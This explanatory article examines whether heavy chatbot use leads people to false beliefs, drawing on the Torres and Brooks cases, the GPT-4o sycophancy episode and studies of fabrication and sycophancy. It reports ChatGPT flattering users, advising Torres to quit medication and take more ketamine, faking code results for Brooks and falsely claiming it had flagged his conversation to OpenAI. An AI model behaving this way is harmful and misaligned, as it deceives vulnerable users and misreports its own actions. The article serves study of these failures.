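# Do Heavy Chatbot Users Come to Believe False Things? Fabrication, Flattery and the Evidence on Fringe Belief

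## What is being asked, and the first reports

A chatbot is a program that answers questions in ordinary language. The best known, OpenAI's ChatGPT, and its rivals, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude, run on large language models, which produce text by predicting which words are likely to come next. People ask these programs about their symptoms, legal worries, marital quarrels and half-formed theories. Some users report that a chatbot confidently told them false things, and a few have come away convinced of a fringe belief, meaning a scientific, medical or conspiratorial claim that the relevant experts reject on the evidence. Whether heavy use tends to lead to such beliefs became a public question in 2025, after newspapers printed the first detailed cases.

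ChatGPT alone has more than 1.2 billion weekly users, over 100 million of them paying, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026). OpenAI had earlier reported 100 million weekly users in November 2023 and 400 million in February 2025, according to ITHome's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026). A poll by KFF, an American health policy organisation, *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026), found that 32% of US adults had asked a chatbot for health information in the past year, the same share as had used social media for it. Most of them wanted quick advice, and some, especially younger adults, had trouble affording or reaching a doctor.

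Neither figure measures heavy use, meaning frequent or prolonged use. Researchers have no common threshold for it. KFF's 32% includes someone who asked about a rash once last spring.

### Three quantities

"Do chatbots make people believe false things?" combines three questions: how often chatbots make false statements, how often they endorse what users say, and whether users' beliefs change. Measuring one of these well doesn't answer the other two.

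A factual error is a false statement by a chatbot, whatever its cause and whether or not it suits the user. The error rate is the share of replies that contain one. At a hypothetical error rate of 1%, a person who asks ten questions a day would get a reply with an error about once every ten days. An error matters more in a reply about chest pain than in one about cooking pasta.

The endorsement rate is how often a chatbot agrees when the user puts forward a false idea. It has to be tested separately, because a chatbot that answers neutral questions almost perfectly may still give in to a user who insists. Researchers can measure both rates with an audit, in which they or their scripts play the user and score the replies. An audit therefore doesn't measure what real users believe.

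Belief change is the difference between a person's rated belief in a claim before and after exposure, compared with a control group where there is one. Suppose people rate their belief in a claim from 0 to 100. Among those who discuss it with a chatbot for a week, the average rises from 40 to 55, while in a control group without the chatbot it rises from 40 to 45. The chatbot's effect is (55 − 40) − (45 − 40), or 10 points, whereas a study with no control group would have reported 15. The effect can be negative if chatbots talk people out of false ideas more than into them.

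### An invented conversation about fillings

Imagine a woman who has felt tired for months. She suspects that mercury from her old amalgam fillings is poisoning her, and she asks a chatbot about it.

Suppose the chatbot replies that amalgam is about a tenth mercury. This is a factual error, since the true figure is about half, and it makes her theory look slightly weaker. Suppose the chatbot then describes a Swedish hospital trial in which 212 exhausted patients had their fillings removed and seven in ten recovered within a month. No such trial exists. This is a fabrication (more commonly called a hallucination), a false statement that the model generates without a source and presents as fact. It also convincingly supports what she already suspects, which makes it a persuasive fabrication. She could still catch it by searching for the trial.

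Now suppose the chatbot invents nothing. It tells her that amalgam fillings release mercury vapour and that mercury can damage the nervous system. Both statements are true, so she would find nothing wrong if she checked them. But it leaves out that the amounts are small, that reviews of the evidence have not found them harmful to most people, and that a doctor would first check her iron, thyroid and sleep. This is selective truth, which means choosing true statements because they support the user's view and leaving out contrary ones.

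*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction using vaccines. In its example, a user has doubts about the flu shot, and the day's news includes both a study that found no link between vaccines and autism and a report of a child's severe allergic reaction. An agreeable chatbot can invent a study that did find a link, or it can mention only the child's reaction.

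A programmer can run the code a chatbot gives her, and bad code often fails visibly, with an error message or a wrong output. Someone with a theory of physics or a self-diagnosis gets no such signal. The woman with the fillings might have them taken out, feel better for some unrelated reason and count that as proof. Use outside programming therefore needs separate study. Still, running code only helps a person who can tell what the code really does, a limit that mattered in the best-documented case of 2025.

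### Training on approval, and the April 2025 update

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with or praise the user at the expense of accuracy. It stems partly from how companies train these systems. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that engineers take a model already trained on a large amount of text and fine-tune it on examples of ideal answers. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to a prompt and is updated to make the responses that score well on a set of reward signals more likely. Some of those signals record whether people liked the answer.

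People often like to hear that they are right. If enough users who share a business plan prefer "this is brilliant" to "your cost estimates are too low", training makes the chatbot more likely to praise plans whether or not they are any good, even if nobody intends this. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes the result as responses that exploit quirks in the human evaluators instead of improving.

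On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, whose training included an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday the 27th the company had changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the matter, called the replies "overly supportive but disingenuous" and acknowledged that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

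The later account better explains why nobody stopped the launch. OpenAI had no test aimed at sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the small group of users who tried it in advance liked it, and the company followed the users' judgement. Asking people whether they like a model is a poor way to detect sycophancy, because a sycophantic model pleases them.

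Those few days cannot explain every case, because some came before them and others after. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report in *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and other company leaders were already getting puzzling emails in March from people who said ChatGPT was shedding light on mysteries of the universe. The conversations that made Eugene Torres and Allan Brooks well known changed direction in May, after the withdrawal.

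### Eugene Torres

Torres, a 42-year-old accountant in Manhattan, started using ChatGPT in 2024 for spreadsheets and legal advice. In May 2025 he and the chatbot began to discuss simulation theory, the idea that the world is a digital copy controlled by a powerful computer. Kashmir Hill told his story in the New York Times that June. The Star's *They asked an AI chatbot questions. The answers sent them spiraling* (2025) reprints the opening of her article, and Longreads (2025) reprints a central passage.

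ChatGPT told Torres that the world was built to contain him and that he was now waking up from it. He spent the next week convinced that he was living in a false universe and had to unplug his mind from it. He asked ChatGPT how to do this and told it which drugs he took. It advised him to give up his sleeping pills and anti-anxiety medication, take more ketamine (a dissociative anaesthetic) and have "minimal interaction" with people. He followed the advice and cut ties with friends and family. When he asked whether he could fly from a 19-storey building, ChatGPT replied, according to Gizmodo's retelling, that he could if he "truly, wholly believed" it.

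### Allan Brooks

The Brooks case is better evidence because he handed over his entire chat history. The New York Times analysed the transcript of more than 3,000 pages, and DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here's how it happens* reprints the resulting article.

Brooks, a 47-year-old corporate recruiter near Toronto who had not finished high school, had used chatbots for a couple of years without trouble. He had asked ChatGPT for recipes and for advice during his divorce, and once asked whether shepherd's pie would kill his dog. "I always felt like it was right," he told the reporters. On 6 May 2025, after watching a video about pi with his eight-year-old son, he asked for a simple explanation of the number. The conversation moved to physics, and Brooks said that current methods seemed like a two-dimensional approach to a four-dimensional universe. ChatGPT called this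 "incredibly insightful". Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who reviewed the transcript, said this was when its replies changed from fairly accurate to flattering.

Over the next 21 days Brooks spent 300 hours in the conversation, about 14 hours a day. He wrote 90,000 words and received more than a million. He and ChatGPT developed "Chronoarithmics", a supposed new mathematics in which numbers emerge over time. Brooks wanted proof, so ChatGPT ran what it presented as simulations and reported that the method had broken industry-standard encryption. At ChatGPT's urging, he wrote to security professionals and government agencies, including the US National Security Agency. One mathematician replied, asking for evidence. ChatGPT said that so few people had replied because the findings were so serious.

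The programmer's check failed in this case. ChatGPT first wrote real programs to attack the encryption, but when they made little progress it faked success, and Brooks could not read the code well enough to notice. Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA who looked at the material for the Times, said that a language model asked to verify something with code will often "just cheat". In *AI妄想症”正在蔓延,聊天机器人开始忽悠用户*, Nolan (2025) reports that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, analysed the log and found that ChatGPT had also repeatedly and falsely claimed to have flagged the conversation to OpenAI.

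Brooks had doubts and asked ChatGPT for a reality check more than 50 times, and it reassured him every time. On the first night, when he asked whether he sounded delusional, it answered that he was "not even remotely crazy" and listed people without formal degrees who had changed the world, including Leonardo da Vinci. The list is an almost pure example of selective truth, because Leonardo did have no degree, but the list left out all the untrained people whose theories of everything failed.

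He stopped believing in the discovery after describing it to Gemini, which put the chance that it was true at close to 0%. He then confronted ChatGPT, which conceded after a long exchange.

### How far two cases reach

Researchers call this pattern a delusional spiral, meaning that a person grows more confident in a false belief over extended chatbot conversations. The term is not a diagnosis. The transcript shows that this can happen and lets a reader follow how, message by message. Brooks is now suing OpenAI, according to *Man vs. Machine* (Milton, 2026), so he has a stake in how people understand those three weeks, but the transcript dates from before the lawsuit.

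We can learn almost nothing from these cases about how often the harm occurs. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users in the summer of 2025, so a harm that struck one user in a million would have produced 700 victims, and one in ten thousand would have produced 70,000. Journalists could have found a handful of striking stories in either case. The almost 300 cases that Chandra and colleagues cite from a group that collects them don't establish the rate either. The Times found Brooks because he had posted about his experience on Reddit. Someone whose long conversation ended in nothing odd has no reason to post, but neither does someone who still believes in his discovery, so the published cases could make the harm look more common or less common than it is.

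The cause is even harder to establish. Gruber (2025), a technology blogger, objected that the Torres article gave plenty of evidence that ChatGPT fed the man's delusions but none that it caused them. Torres had raised the simulation idea himself, and Gruber took his medications as a sign that he was already unwell. That inference is weak, since many people take medication for sleep or anxiety and never lose touch with reality. But the main objection stands, because nobody can say what Torres would have come to believe that May without a chatbot. Retellings also tend to lose caveats. Citing Torres and his mother, Hill wrote that he had no history of mental illness "that might cause breaks with reality"; Chandra and colleagues summarized this as no prior history of mental illness.

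The experts disagree about Brooks as well. Nina Vasan, a Stanford psychiatrist who read hundreds of pages of the chat, saw "signs of a manic episode with psychotic features" and thought his cannabis use was significant. Brooks replied that he had smoked for decades without such problems, and his therapist did not consider him psychotic or clinically delusional. He had also used the chatbot in ordinary ways for two years without forming a grand theory, and the 14-hour days came once he had begun to think he was on to something, so the belief may have led to the heavy use as much as the reverse.

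The Times reporters ran one small experiment to look for a cause. They gave Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash excerpts from the middle of the Brooks conversation, fewer than 20 messages each time, and asked for the next reply. Both confirmed the breakthroughs, much as ChatGPT had, even though a Gemini chatbot had dismissed the same story when Brooks told it from the beginning. This suggests that the accumulated conversation did more than the brand of chatbot to keep the story going. However, the experiment used one man's transcript and models from 2025, and it tested only the chatbot's side of the exchange.

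## The view that made-up facts are the main problem

The simplest explanation of what happened to Allan Brooks is that ChatGPT gave him false information. It wrote that his method had broken industry-standard encryption, and anyone who believed that would have good reason to warn the National Security Agency. On this view, heavy users reason sensibly from false statements, which they cannot tell from true ones because the chatbot writes both in the same assured tone. The false statements mislead them, though flattery may keep them in the conversation.

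For this to be right, chatbots must state falsehoods often enough to matter, and people must believe them.

### Why a model guesses

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-source model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because his birthday is in the autumn.

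Their explanation starts with pretraining, when a model learns the patterns of language from a very large amount of text. Models rarely misspell words because spelling follows patterns, but birthdays don't. If the training text hardly mentions someone's birthday, the model has little basis for choosing among 365 dates.

Kalai and colleagues make this precise by comparing writing with an easier task, judging whether a given statement is valid. Imagine a test in which half the statements are true and half are errors picked at random. Any language model can take it: count a statement as valid if the model gives it more than a set probability, and as an error otherwise. They prove that, roughly,

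error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in judging.

So a model that misjudges 10% of the statements in some field will write false ones at least about 20% of the time. The exact bound is lower by two terms, one that is small when a question has many more wrong answers than right ones and one that is small when the model's probabilities are well calibrated. The bound holds even if every sentence in the training text is true. A related result is that if 20% of birthdays appear exactly once in that text, a model that has only been pretrained should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

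This matters for someone with an unusual theory about her health. Thousands of web pages mention that iron deficiency causes tiredness, but the result of one small trial on dental fillings may appear on a single page. If the argument is right, models should fabricate most about obscure studies and minor findings, which unusual theories tend to depend on.

When companies refine the model after pretraining, they could teach it to admit ignorance. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Most give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Suppose a model is 20% confident in an answer. The expected score of guessing is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.2, while "I don't know" scores 0, so the model should guess. The same is true even at 1% confidence. If the test takes off a point for each wrong answer, the expected score of the 20% guess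 becomes 0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.6, and the model scores higher by saying "I don't know".

Their proposal is to state a confidence threshold t in the instructions and to deduct t/(1 − t) points for an error. A guess made with confidence c then scores, on average,

c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t),

which is above zero exactly when c is greater than t. A threshold of 0.5 gives a penalty of 1, and 0.9 gives a penalty of 9. (For 0.75 the paper prints a penalty of 2, but its formula gives 3.) They looked at ten widely used tests and found that nine gave no credit at all for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit.

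There are reasons to be cautious about *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. Vempala, one of its co-authors, described the work as "entirely theoretical" in a talk of the same name. It predicts that different scoring would produce less overconfident models but doesn't demonstrate it. His three co-authors work at OpenAI, which chooses how to train its own models and so has some interest in blaming benchmarks used across the field.

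The tests may not be the only cause either. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points to the people who rate answers during training, who often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one. A plausible invention can therefore earn more reward than "I don't know." Sycophancy comes partly from the same reliance on human approval, so fabrication and flattery are harder to separate than the two rival views suggest.

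Researchers also disagree about whether anyone can eliminate the problem. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can match the truth on every possible input. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), the company's summary of the Kalai paper, argues that hallucinations are not inevitable because a model can decline to answer when it is uncertain. These claims are compatible, since a model that declines to answer fails to give the truth without stating a falsehood.

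### How often chatbots get facts wrong

OpenAI's summary compares two of its smaller models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older one, o4-mini, got 24% right and 75% wrong, and declined to answer 1%. The newer one, gpt-5-thinking-mini, got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined 52%. A scoreboard that counts only correct answers would rank the older model higher. If each correct answer earned a point and each error lost one, the older model would score −51 over 100 questions and the newer one −4.

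An error here means a specific answer that is wrong. OpenAI reported the results for its own models and doesn't state whether they could search the web, though such low accuracy suggests that they could not. Almost all of the drop in errors from 75% to 26% came from the newer model declining to answer more often. When it answered, it was wrong in 26 cases out of 48, or 54% of the time, which is the more relevant figure for a user who receives a confident answer. OpenAI also notes that some models get close to 100% on tests of this kind, and the comparison dates from September 2025, so it is better evidence of the direction of change than of how the chatbots people use now perform.

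Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) found a much lower rate in a study of persuasion, *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, in which GPT-5 argued for assigned answers to reasoning questions. When the assigned answer was correct, 4.8% of its conversations contained a false statement. A later model, GPT-5.5, judged the statements, and the paper mentions no search tool. Nearly half of the errors concerned a single question, whether the Earth would be smoother than a billiard ball if it shrank to the same size. GPT-5 repeatedly gave the height of the shrunken Mount Everest as about 0.15 mm, when it would be around 0.04 mm. Human participants in the same role made false statements in 35% of conversations, and some of theirs were further off, such as that Everest is less than a mile tall.

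Chatbots still make errors with web search on, but the errors are of a different kind and take work to find. For *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) looked for questions that chatbots get wrong in a public collection where users had rated both of two models' answers as bad. Current models could answer most of these correctly. The researchers kept one and wrote five more, choosing facts on which online sources conflict or questions whose wording contains a trap. One question asked which single man-eating animal has killed the most people. The answer is the Champawat tigress, which lived in Nepal and northern India in the late 19th century, but a chatbot will sometimes answer "the mosquito".

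The figures 75%, 26% and 4.8% don't measure how much more reliable chatbots have become, because the first two are shares of quiz questions and the third is a share of conversations in which the model already had the right answer. Error rates also depend on how hard the test is, and Yazan and colleagues made theirs harder by discarding the questions that models could answer. Longer replies are also more likely to contain an error. If each statement has a 1% chance of being false, independently of the others, a reply with 30 statements has a 26% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰) of containing at least one false statement.

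Error rates for news, citations and health questions also depend on what counts as an error. A journalist checking news answers may count a missing source, and a doctor checking health answers may count a missing warning, but neither would count in a quiz marked against an answer key. Most tallies also give the same weight to a wrong height for Everest and an invented clinical trial, although only the invented trial might lead someone to have their fillings removed.

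### Do people believe wrong answers?

Jones and colleagues ran four experiments on this. Participants answered 30 two-option questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, and rated their confidence. In the first three experiments, they got about half right. Each participant then discussed five of the questions with an advisor, for up to five minutes per question. The advisor was usually a language model. The researchers told the model to argue for an assigned answer as persuasively as possible and allowed it to lie. Over the first four conversations, the advisor was either always right, right half the time or always wrong. In the fifth, it disagreed with the participant, and the researchers counted how often the participant switched to its answer.

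Participants learned the correct answer after each conversation in the first experiment but never in the second. In both, the fifth conversation was about a question the participant felt unsure about. The third experiment assigned feedback at random, and its last question was the one the participant had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), which made the advisor's job much harder. The table shows the share of participants who adopted the advisor's answer in the last conversation.

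| Experiment | Advisor always right before | Right half the time | Always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, with feedback | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2, no feedback | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3, with feedback | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| 3, no feedback | 38% | not tested | 48% |

Without feedback, four wrong answers in a row did not measurably lower participants' trust in the advisor (the difference between 38% and 48% is not statistically significant). Participants mostly began by trusting the advisor and lost that trust only when they saw it fail. This is the best evidence for the view that false content misleads people, because someone asking about her symptoms or her theory of gravity usually gets no feedback either, unlike a programmer whose code crashes.

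The explanations mattered as well as the answers. In the third experiment, 17% of participants who saw only a one-line message stating which answer was correct adopted that answer, compared with 42% of those who had a conversation. Prior knowledge gave people some protection. Pooling the experiments, Jones and colleagues estimate that people with 50% initial confidence were only about one percentage point more likely to be persuaded of a true answer than a false one, while at 90% confidence the gap was about 17 points. But people tend to ask chatbots about things they don't know, so they often lack this protection.

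The advisors also relied mainly on false statements. When the model argued for a wrong answer, 94% of its conversations contained them. Across all 3,563 conversations, with human and model advisors, only 51 contained misleading statements but no false ones. Selective truth could still be a serious danger elsewhere, because these questions had provable answers, which leave little room for it. A question such as whether old fillings explain a woman's tiredness leaves far more. The human coders also agreed poorly on what counted as misleading.

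A bigger weakness of these experiments as evidence about everyday use is that the advisor was trying to deceive. A chatbot that gets a date wrong by accident doesn't select the most persuasive defence of its mistake. The researchers also measured belief right after a short conversation, on questions that no one had much reason to care about, so the results show how easily people accept an answer but not whether they still believe it a month later.

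Advisors that flattered the participant succeeded more often, even when the analysis counted only flattery in the opening message. The researchers didn't assign flattery at random, so this is a correlation. A model evidently doesn't need much flattery to be convincing, though. GPT-5, the advisor in the fourth experiment, flattered in only 8% of conversations, compared with 40% for GPT-4.5 on the same questions. Participants still agreed with GPT-5 83% of the time, compared with 65% for human advisors.

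Yazan and colleagues tested something closer to an unintended error. They showed 199 people six multiple-choice questions with a chatbot's answer to each, and half the answers were wrong. Participants could question the chatbot further, search the web or use any other source. Some got a neutral chatbot, while others got a warm one that gave the same facts but opened with "Amazing question!" and used emojis.

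When the chatbot was wrong, the warm version roughly doubled the odds that people would agree with it, after the researchers adjusted for trust, confidence and other factors. The effect only just reached statistical significance, and warmth did not significantly reduce the number of correct answers. When asked how they had decided what to trust, only 7 of the 199 participants mentioned the chatbot's tone, and 4 of those found it off-putting.

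### Do users check?

The encyclopedia comparison leaves out that users can protect themselves by looking things up. In *Verification Without Distrust*, Pyae (2026) surveyed 153 people recruited from technology-oriented online communities. Most were students, and two-thirds used chatbots daily. Of the 153, 67% agreed that "Before I act on chatbot information, I double-check it", and about one in ten disagreed. When asked what they always verify, 68% named factual content. People who trusted chatbots more were no less likely to report checking.

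Yazan and colleagues used a browser extension to log the pages people opened. Whether people checked the chatbot's answers depended on the person and hardly at all on the question. Of the participants, 82 visited websites other than AI tools on all six questions, and 63 did so on none. The accuracy of the chatbot's answer had no detectable effect on checking. People who trusted chatbots more were much less likely to look elsewhere, which contradicts Pyae's result.

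The tracked behaviour deserves more weight than the self-reports, since most people like to think of themselves as careful. But it has its own bias, because many of those invited dropped out when they learned they would have to install the extension, and those who stayed knew they were being tracked. A third of them still never opened an ordinary website, so the share may well be higher when people aren't being tracked.

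Visiting more ordinary websites did not predict more correct answers either, perhaps because the researchers had chosen questions on which websites disagree. People who consulted a second AI tool did better. Brooks similarly stopped believing in his discovery after taking it to Gemini, but he had to start a fresh conversation for this to work.

In this study, frequent chatbot users trusted chatbots more and also knew more about how they work. When the chatbot was wrong, people who trusted chatbots more gave fewer correct answers, while people who knew more about them gave more. The researchers left frequency of use out of their models because it overlapped with both trust and knowledge, so the study can't show whether heavy users' extra knowledge makes up for their extra trust.

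### Would fewer errors mean less harm?

If fabrication drives the harm, harm per user should fall as chatbots get more accurate. Nobody can check this yet, because there is no reliable count of users who come to hold fringe beliefs. Press reports are not a substitute for that count. ChatGPT's weekly users have roughly tripled since February 2025, from 400 million to more than 1.2 billion, so the number of people misled could stay level even if each user's risk fell by two-thirds.

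People also believe an accurate source more readily, which complicates the prediction. In Jones and colleagues' first experiment, when the advisor argued for a wrong answer at the end, it persuaded 96% of those who had known it to be always right and 71% of those who had known it to be right half the time. Those groups contained only 24 and 21 people. But if the figures hold, and a chatbot's error rate drops from 10% to 5% while the share of its errors that users believe rises from 71% to 96%, the false answers they accept would fall from 7.1 to 4.8 in every hundred, so halving the errors would remove only about a third of the false beliefs.

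A deeper problem with this view is that made-up facts need not push someone toward any one belief. The three birthdays that DeepSeek-V3 gave for Kalai were wrong in no particular direction. Someone who absorbs a thousand such errors will be misinformed about many small things, but there is no reason these should add up to a theory of mercury poisoning or a new mathematics. Some will even count against the mercury theory, as when the imaginary chatbot understated the amount of mercury in a filling.

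A defender of the view has two good replies. One is that evenly split errors can still move users toward a fringe belief if they check selectively. Yazan and colleagues cite earlier research showing that people tend not to check results that confirm what they already believe. Suppose a chatbot makes ten errors about fillings, five that support the woman's theory and five that undermine it. If she checks the unwelcome ones and catches four, but checks and catches only one of the welcome ones, she is left with four false reasons to believe her theory and one false reason to doubt it.

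The other reply is that a model's guesses fit the premise of the question. One of the six questions in the same study asked which global investment firm had committed a $5 billion fund to India in 2025. Chatbots tended to name a firm even though none had done so, and the wrong answer in the experiment was BlackRock. Similarly, someone who asks which trial showed that removing fillings cures fatigue may get an invented trial, because the question presupposes that one exists. Flattery isn't needed to explain this kind of persuasive fabrication. Audits can measure how often chatbots accept false premises about science and medicine.

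Neither reply quite covers Brooks. He did look for unwelcome answers, and his 50-odd requests for a reality check produced none. If a chatbot wrongly reassured people nine times out of ten, and each reply were independent of the last, the chance of 50 wrong reassurances in a row would be 0.9⁵⁰, or about half of one percent. A chatbot that merely guessed would almost certainly have told Brooks he was wrong at some point in those three weeks. ChatGPT's replies were not independent, because each drew on the conversation so far, but that doesn't explain why the conversation kept pushing its errors in the same direction. For this reason, Chandra and colleagues have simulated the difference between random and flattering falsehoods.

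## The view that agreement misleads users even when every statement is true

On this view, a chatbot that looks for something agreeable to say can convince a user of something false by selecting only true statements that support it. Checking each statement won't protect her, so making chatbots more accurate would solve only part of the problem.

### A conversation in four steps

Chandra and colleagues turned this idea into a mathematical model. A simulated user is trying to decide whether vaccines are safe or dangerous. In the model they are safe, but she starts out undecided, at 50%. Every round of the conversation has the same four steps:

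1. She voices an opinion, picked at random in proportion to her beliefs. If she is 70% sure that vaccines are dangerous, she says so in 70% of rounds.
2. The chatbot privately receives two facts about vaccines, such as items from the day's news.
3. It chooses a reply.
4. She updates her belief by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence.

Each fact is weak evidence. Because vaccines are safe in the model, a fact points towards safety with probability 3/5 and towards danger with probability 2/5. If vaccines were dangerous, these probabilities would be reversed. So an alarming reply multiplies her odds that vaccines are dangerous by (3/5) ÷ (2/5) = 1.5, and a reassuring reply divides them by 1.5. One alarming reply takes her from 50% to 60%. To be 99% sure that vaccines are dangerous, she needs odds of 99 to 1. Since 1.5¹¹ is about 86 and 1.5¹²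 is about 130, she reaches that level once she has heard 12 more alarming replies than reassuring ones. If this happens within 100 rounds, Chandra and colleagues call it a catastrophic delusional spiral. They simulated 10,000 conversations for each version of the chatbot.

The user assumes that the chatbot picks one of its two facts at random and reports it truthfully. An impartial chatbot does that. A sycophantic one gives whatever reply will most strengthen the opinion she just expressed, even if it has to invent a fact. The researchers varied the share of sycophantic replies from none to all.

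Almost no users spiralled with the impartial chatbot, but the rate was significantly higher even when only a tenth of the replies were sycophantic. When all the replies were sycophantic, half the users became sure that vaccines are dangerous. The other half became sure that vaccines are safe, but only because the chatbot happened to reinforce that opinion.

Chandra and colleagues also tried a chatbot that invents facts at random, regardless of what the user thinks. It misled users too, but significantly less often. With random inventions, a user's belief is equally likely to move one step up or down each round, and she has about a 23% chance of moving a net 12 steps in the wrong direction within 100 rounds. With sycophantic inventions, the chance is 50%. The difference comes from feedback. Once she has drifted by chance towards a false belief, she voices it more often, so the sycophantic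 chatbot supports it more often. This would explain why ChatGPT's errors kept pushing Brooks in the same direction.

### When every fact is true

In the next version, the chatbot can report only true facts, though it still chooses the one that suits the user. When she says that vaccines are dangerous, it can agree truthfully if at least one of its two facts points that way. The chance that neither does is 3/5 × 3/5 = 0.36, so a chatbot that always flatters will support her in 64% of those rounds. When she says that vaccines are safe, she hears an alarming fact only if both facts are alarming, which happens in 2/5 × 2/5 = 16% of rounds. If q is her belief that vaccines are dangerous, the share of alarming replies is

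0.64q + 0.16(1 − q) = 0.16 + 0.48q.

This passes one half when q is about 0.71. Below that point the replies tend to move her back toward the truth, and above it further away. If she starts at 50%, three more alarming replies than reassuring ones are enough to take her to 77%.

Chandra and colleagues found that the truthful chatbot caused fewer spirals than the one that made things up. But the truthful chatbot's rate of spirals still rose with sycophancy, and it was significantly above the impartial baseline even when only a tenth of the replies were sycophantic.

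The same settings also show how much depends on where the user starts. The table gives the calculated chance that she ever becomes 99% sure of the falsehood. (It ignores the 100-round limit, which would lower the figures slightly.)

| Initial belief in the falsehood | Impartial chatbot | Truthful chatbot that always flatters |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 0.8% | 15% |
| 77% | 3% | 57% |

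The extra risk is large for someone who arrives with a strong suspicion, like the woman who blames her fillings, but almost zero for someone already fairly sure of the truth, because the chatbot then mostly confirms what is true. Chandra and colleagues report that a prior belief closer to the truth lowers all the rates without changing the pattern between chatbots, but in this calculation a strong enough prior belief in the truth removes the difference between these two chatbots.

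### Users who suspect flattery

To test whether a warning is enough to protect users, Chandra and colleagues simulated a user who knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic but not how often. After each reply, she revises her estimates of how dangerous vaccines are and how much the chatbot flatters. If it agrees with her too regularly, she starts to discount what it tells her.

Suspicion reduced the number of spirals at every level of sycophancy but didn't eliminate them. When the chatbot could invent facts, the rate of spirals stayed significantly above the impartial baseline when 10% to 50% of its replies were sycophantic. The rate fell at 60% and above because constant agreement is easy to detect. Chandra and colleagues compare the persistence of spirals despite suspicion to a known result in economics, that a prosecutor who chooses which evidence to gather can win more convictions even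 if the judge knows exactly what he is doing.

Among suspicious users, the truthful chatbot caused more spirals than the one that made things up. The researchers think this is because selecting true facts leaves less statistical evidence than inventing false ones. If so, a company that removed fabrications but not sycophancy would make the flattery harder for its most suspicious users to detect.

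Chandra and colleagues note that Torres and Brooks both came to suspect that ChatGPT was flattering them, and both carried on. This fits the model, but two cases can't confirm it, and the model's users are all simulated. The model shows that presenting only selected truths is enough to mislead someone who reasons well, provided that she takes in evidence as the simulated user does.

### A number puzzle

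Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, make a similar argument about examples and then test it on people. Someone with a theory asks a chatbot for more evidence. An unbiased source would draw its examples from the world, but a sycophantic chatbot gives her the kind she would see if her theory were true. If she mistakes these examples for independent evidence, she becomes more confident without learning anything about whether the theory is true.

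Batista and Griffiths prove that people who reason perfectly but make this mistake get no closer to the truth as a group. Averaged over the theories they start with and the examples they receive,

p(theory | old evidence and new example) = p(theory | old evidence).

Suppose 70 out of 100 people favour a wrong explanation and 30 favour the right one. After many rounds with the chatbot, about 70 will still favour the wrong one, but each will be more certain of it. With unbiased examples, all 100 would move towards the right one. The argument doesn't depend on anyone being biased or wanting to be right.

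The test used a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1960. The 557 participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and had to guess the rule behind them. The rule was that all three numbers are even, but people tend to guess something narrower, such as "numbers that go up by two". Participants rated their confidence from 0 to 100, received a new sequence from GPT-5.1, guessed again, and then repeated the process once. GPT-5.1's instructions differed between groups. One version offered sequences that fitted the participant's guess (8-10-12, for example), and another offered ones that obeyed the rule but contradicted the guess (2-8-14). A third took even numbers from a random list, and the default version had no instructions about which sequences to choose.

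| Sequences from GPT-5.1 | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| Contradicting the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| Fitting the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| Default | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

People who saw random even numbers found the rule five times as often as those who used the default chatbot. Most of them still failed, but they stopped trusting their wrong guesses, while users of the default chatbot became slightly surer of theirs. Praise doesn't seem to have caused the difference. A fifth version was told to make participants feel intelligent and correct, but not which sequences to choose, and 11.8% of its users found the rule, which was no worse than with the default.

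The other comparisons are weaker. Batista and Griffiths predicted that sequences fitting the guess would produce fewer discoveries than sequences contradicting it, but the difference (8.4% versus 14.1%) was not statistically significant. The default chatbot did significantly worse than the contradicting one only on a one-sided test, which checks for a difference in just the predicted direction. The researchers also conclude that the default chatbot was equivalent to the one that deliberately confirmed people's guesses, but for discovery rates they counted any difference within about 12 points as equivalent, and that margin is larger than either chatbot's discovery rate.

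Dropout was also uneven. In the random-number group, 16.1% of people never gave a final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% of those whose guesses the chatbot confirmed. If the people who left were the ones who were stuck, the random-number group looks more successful than it was. But this could not explain the whole gap, because even if everyone who left had failed to find the rule, the group's discovery rate would fall only to about 25%.

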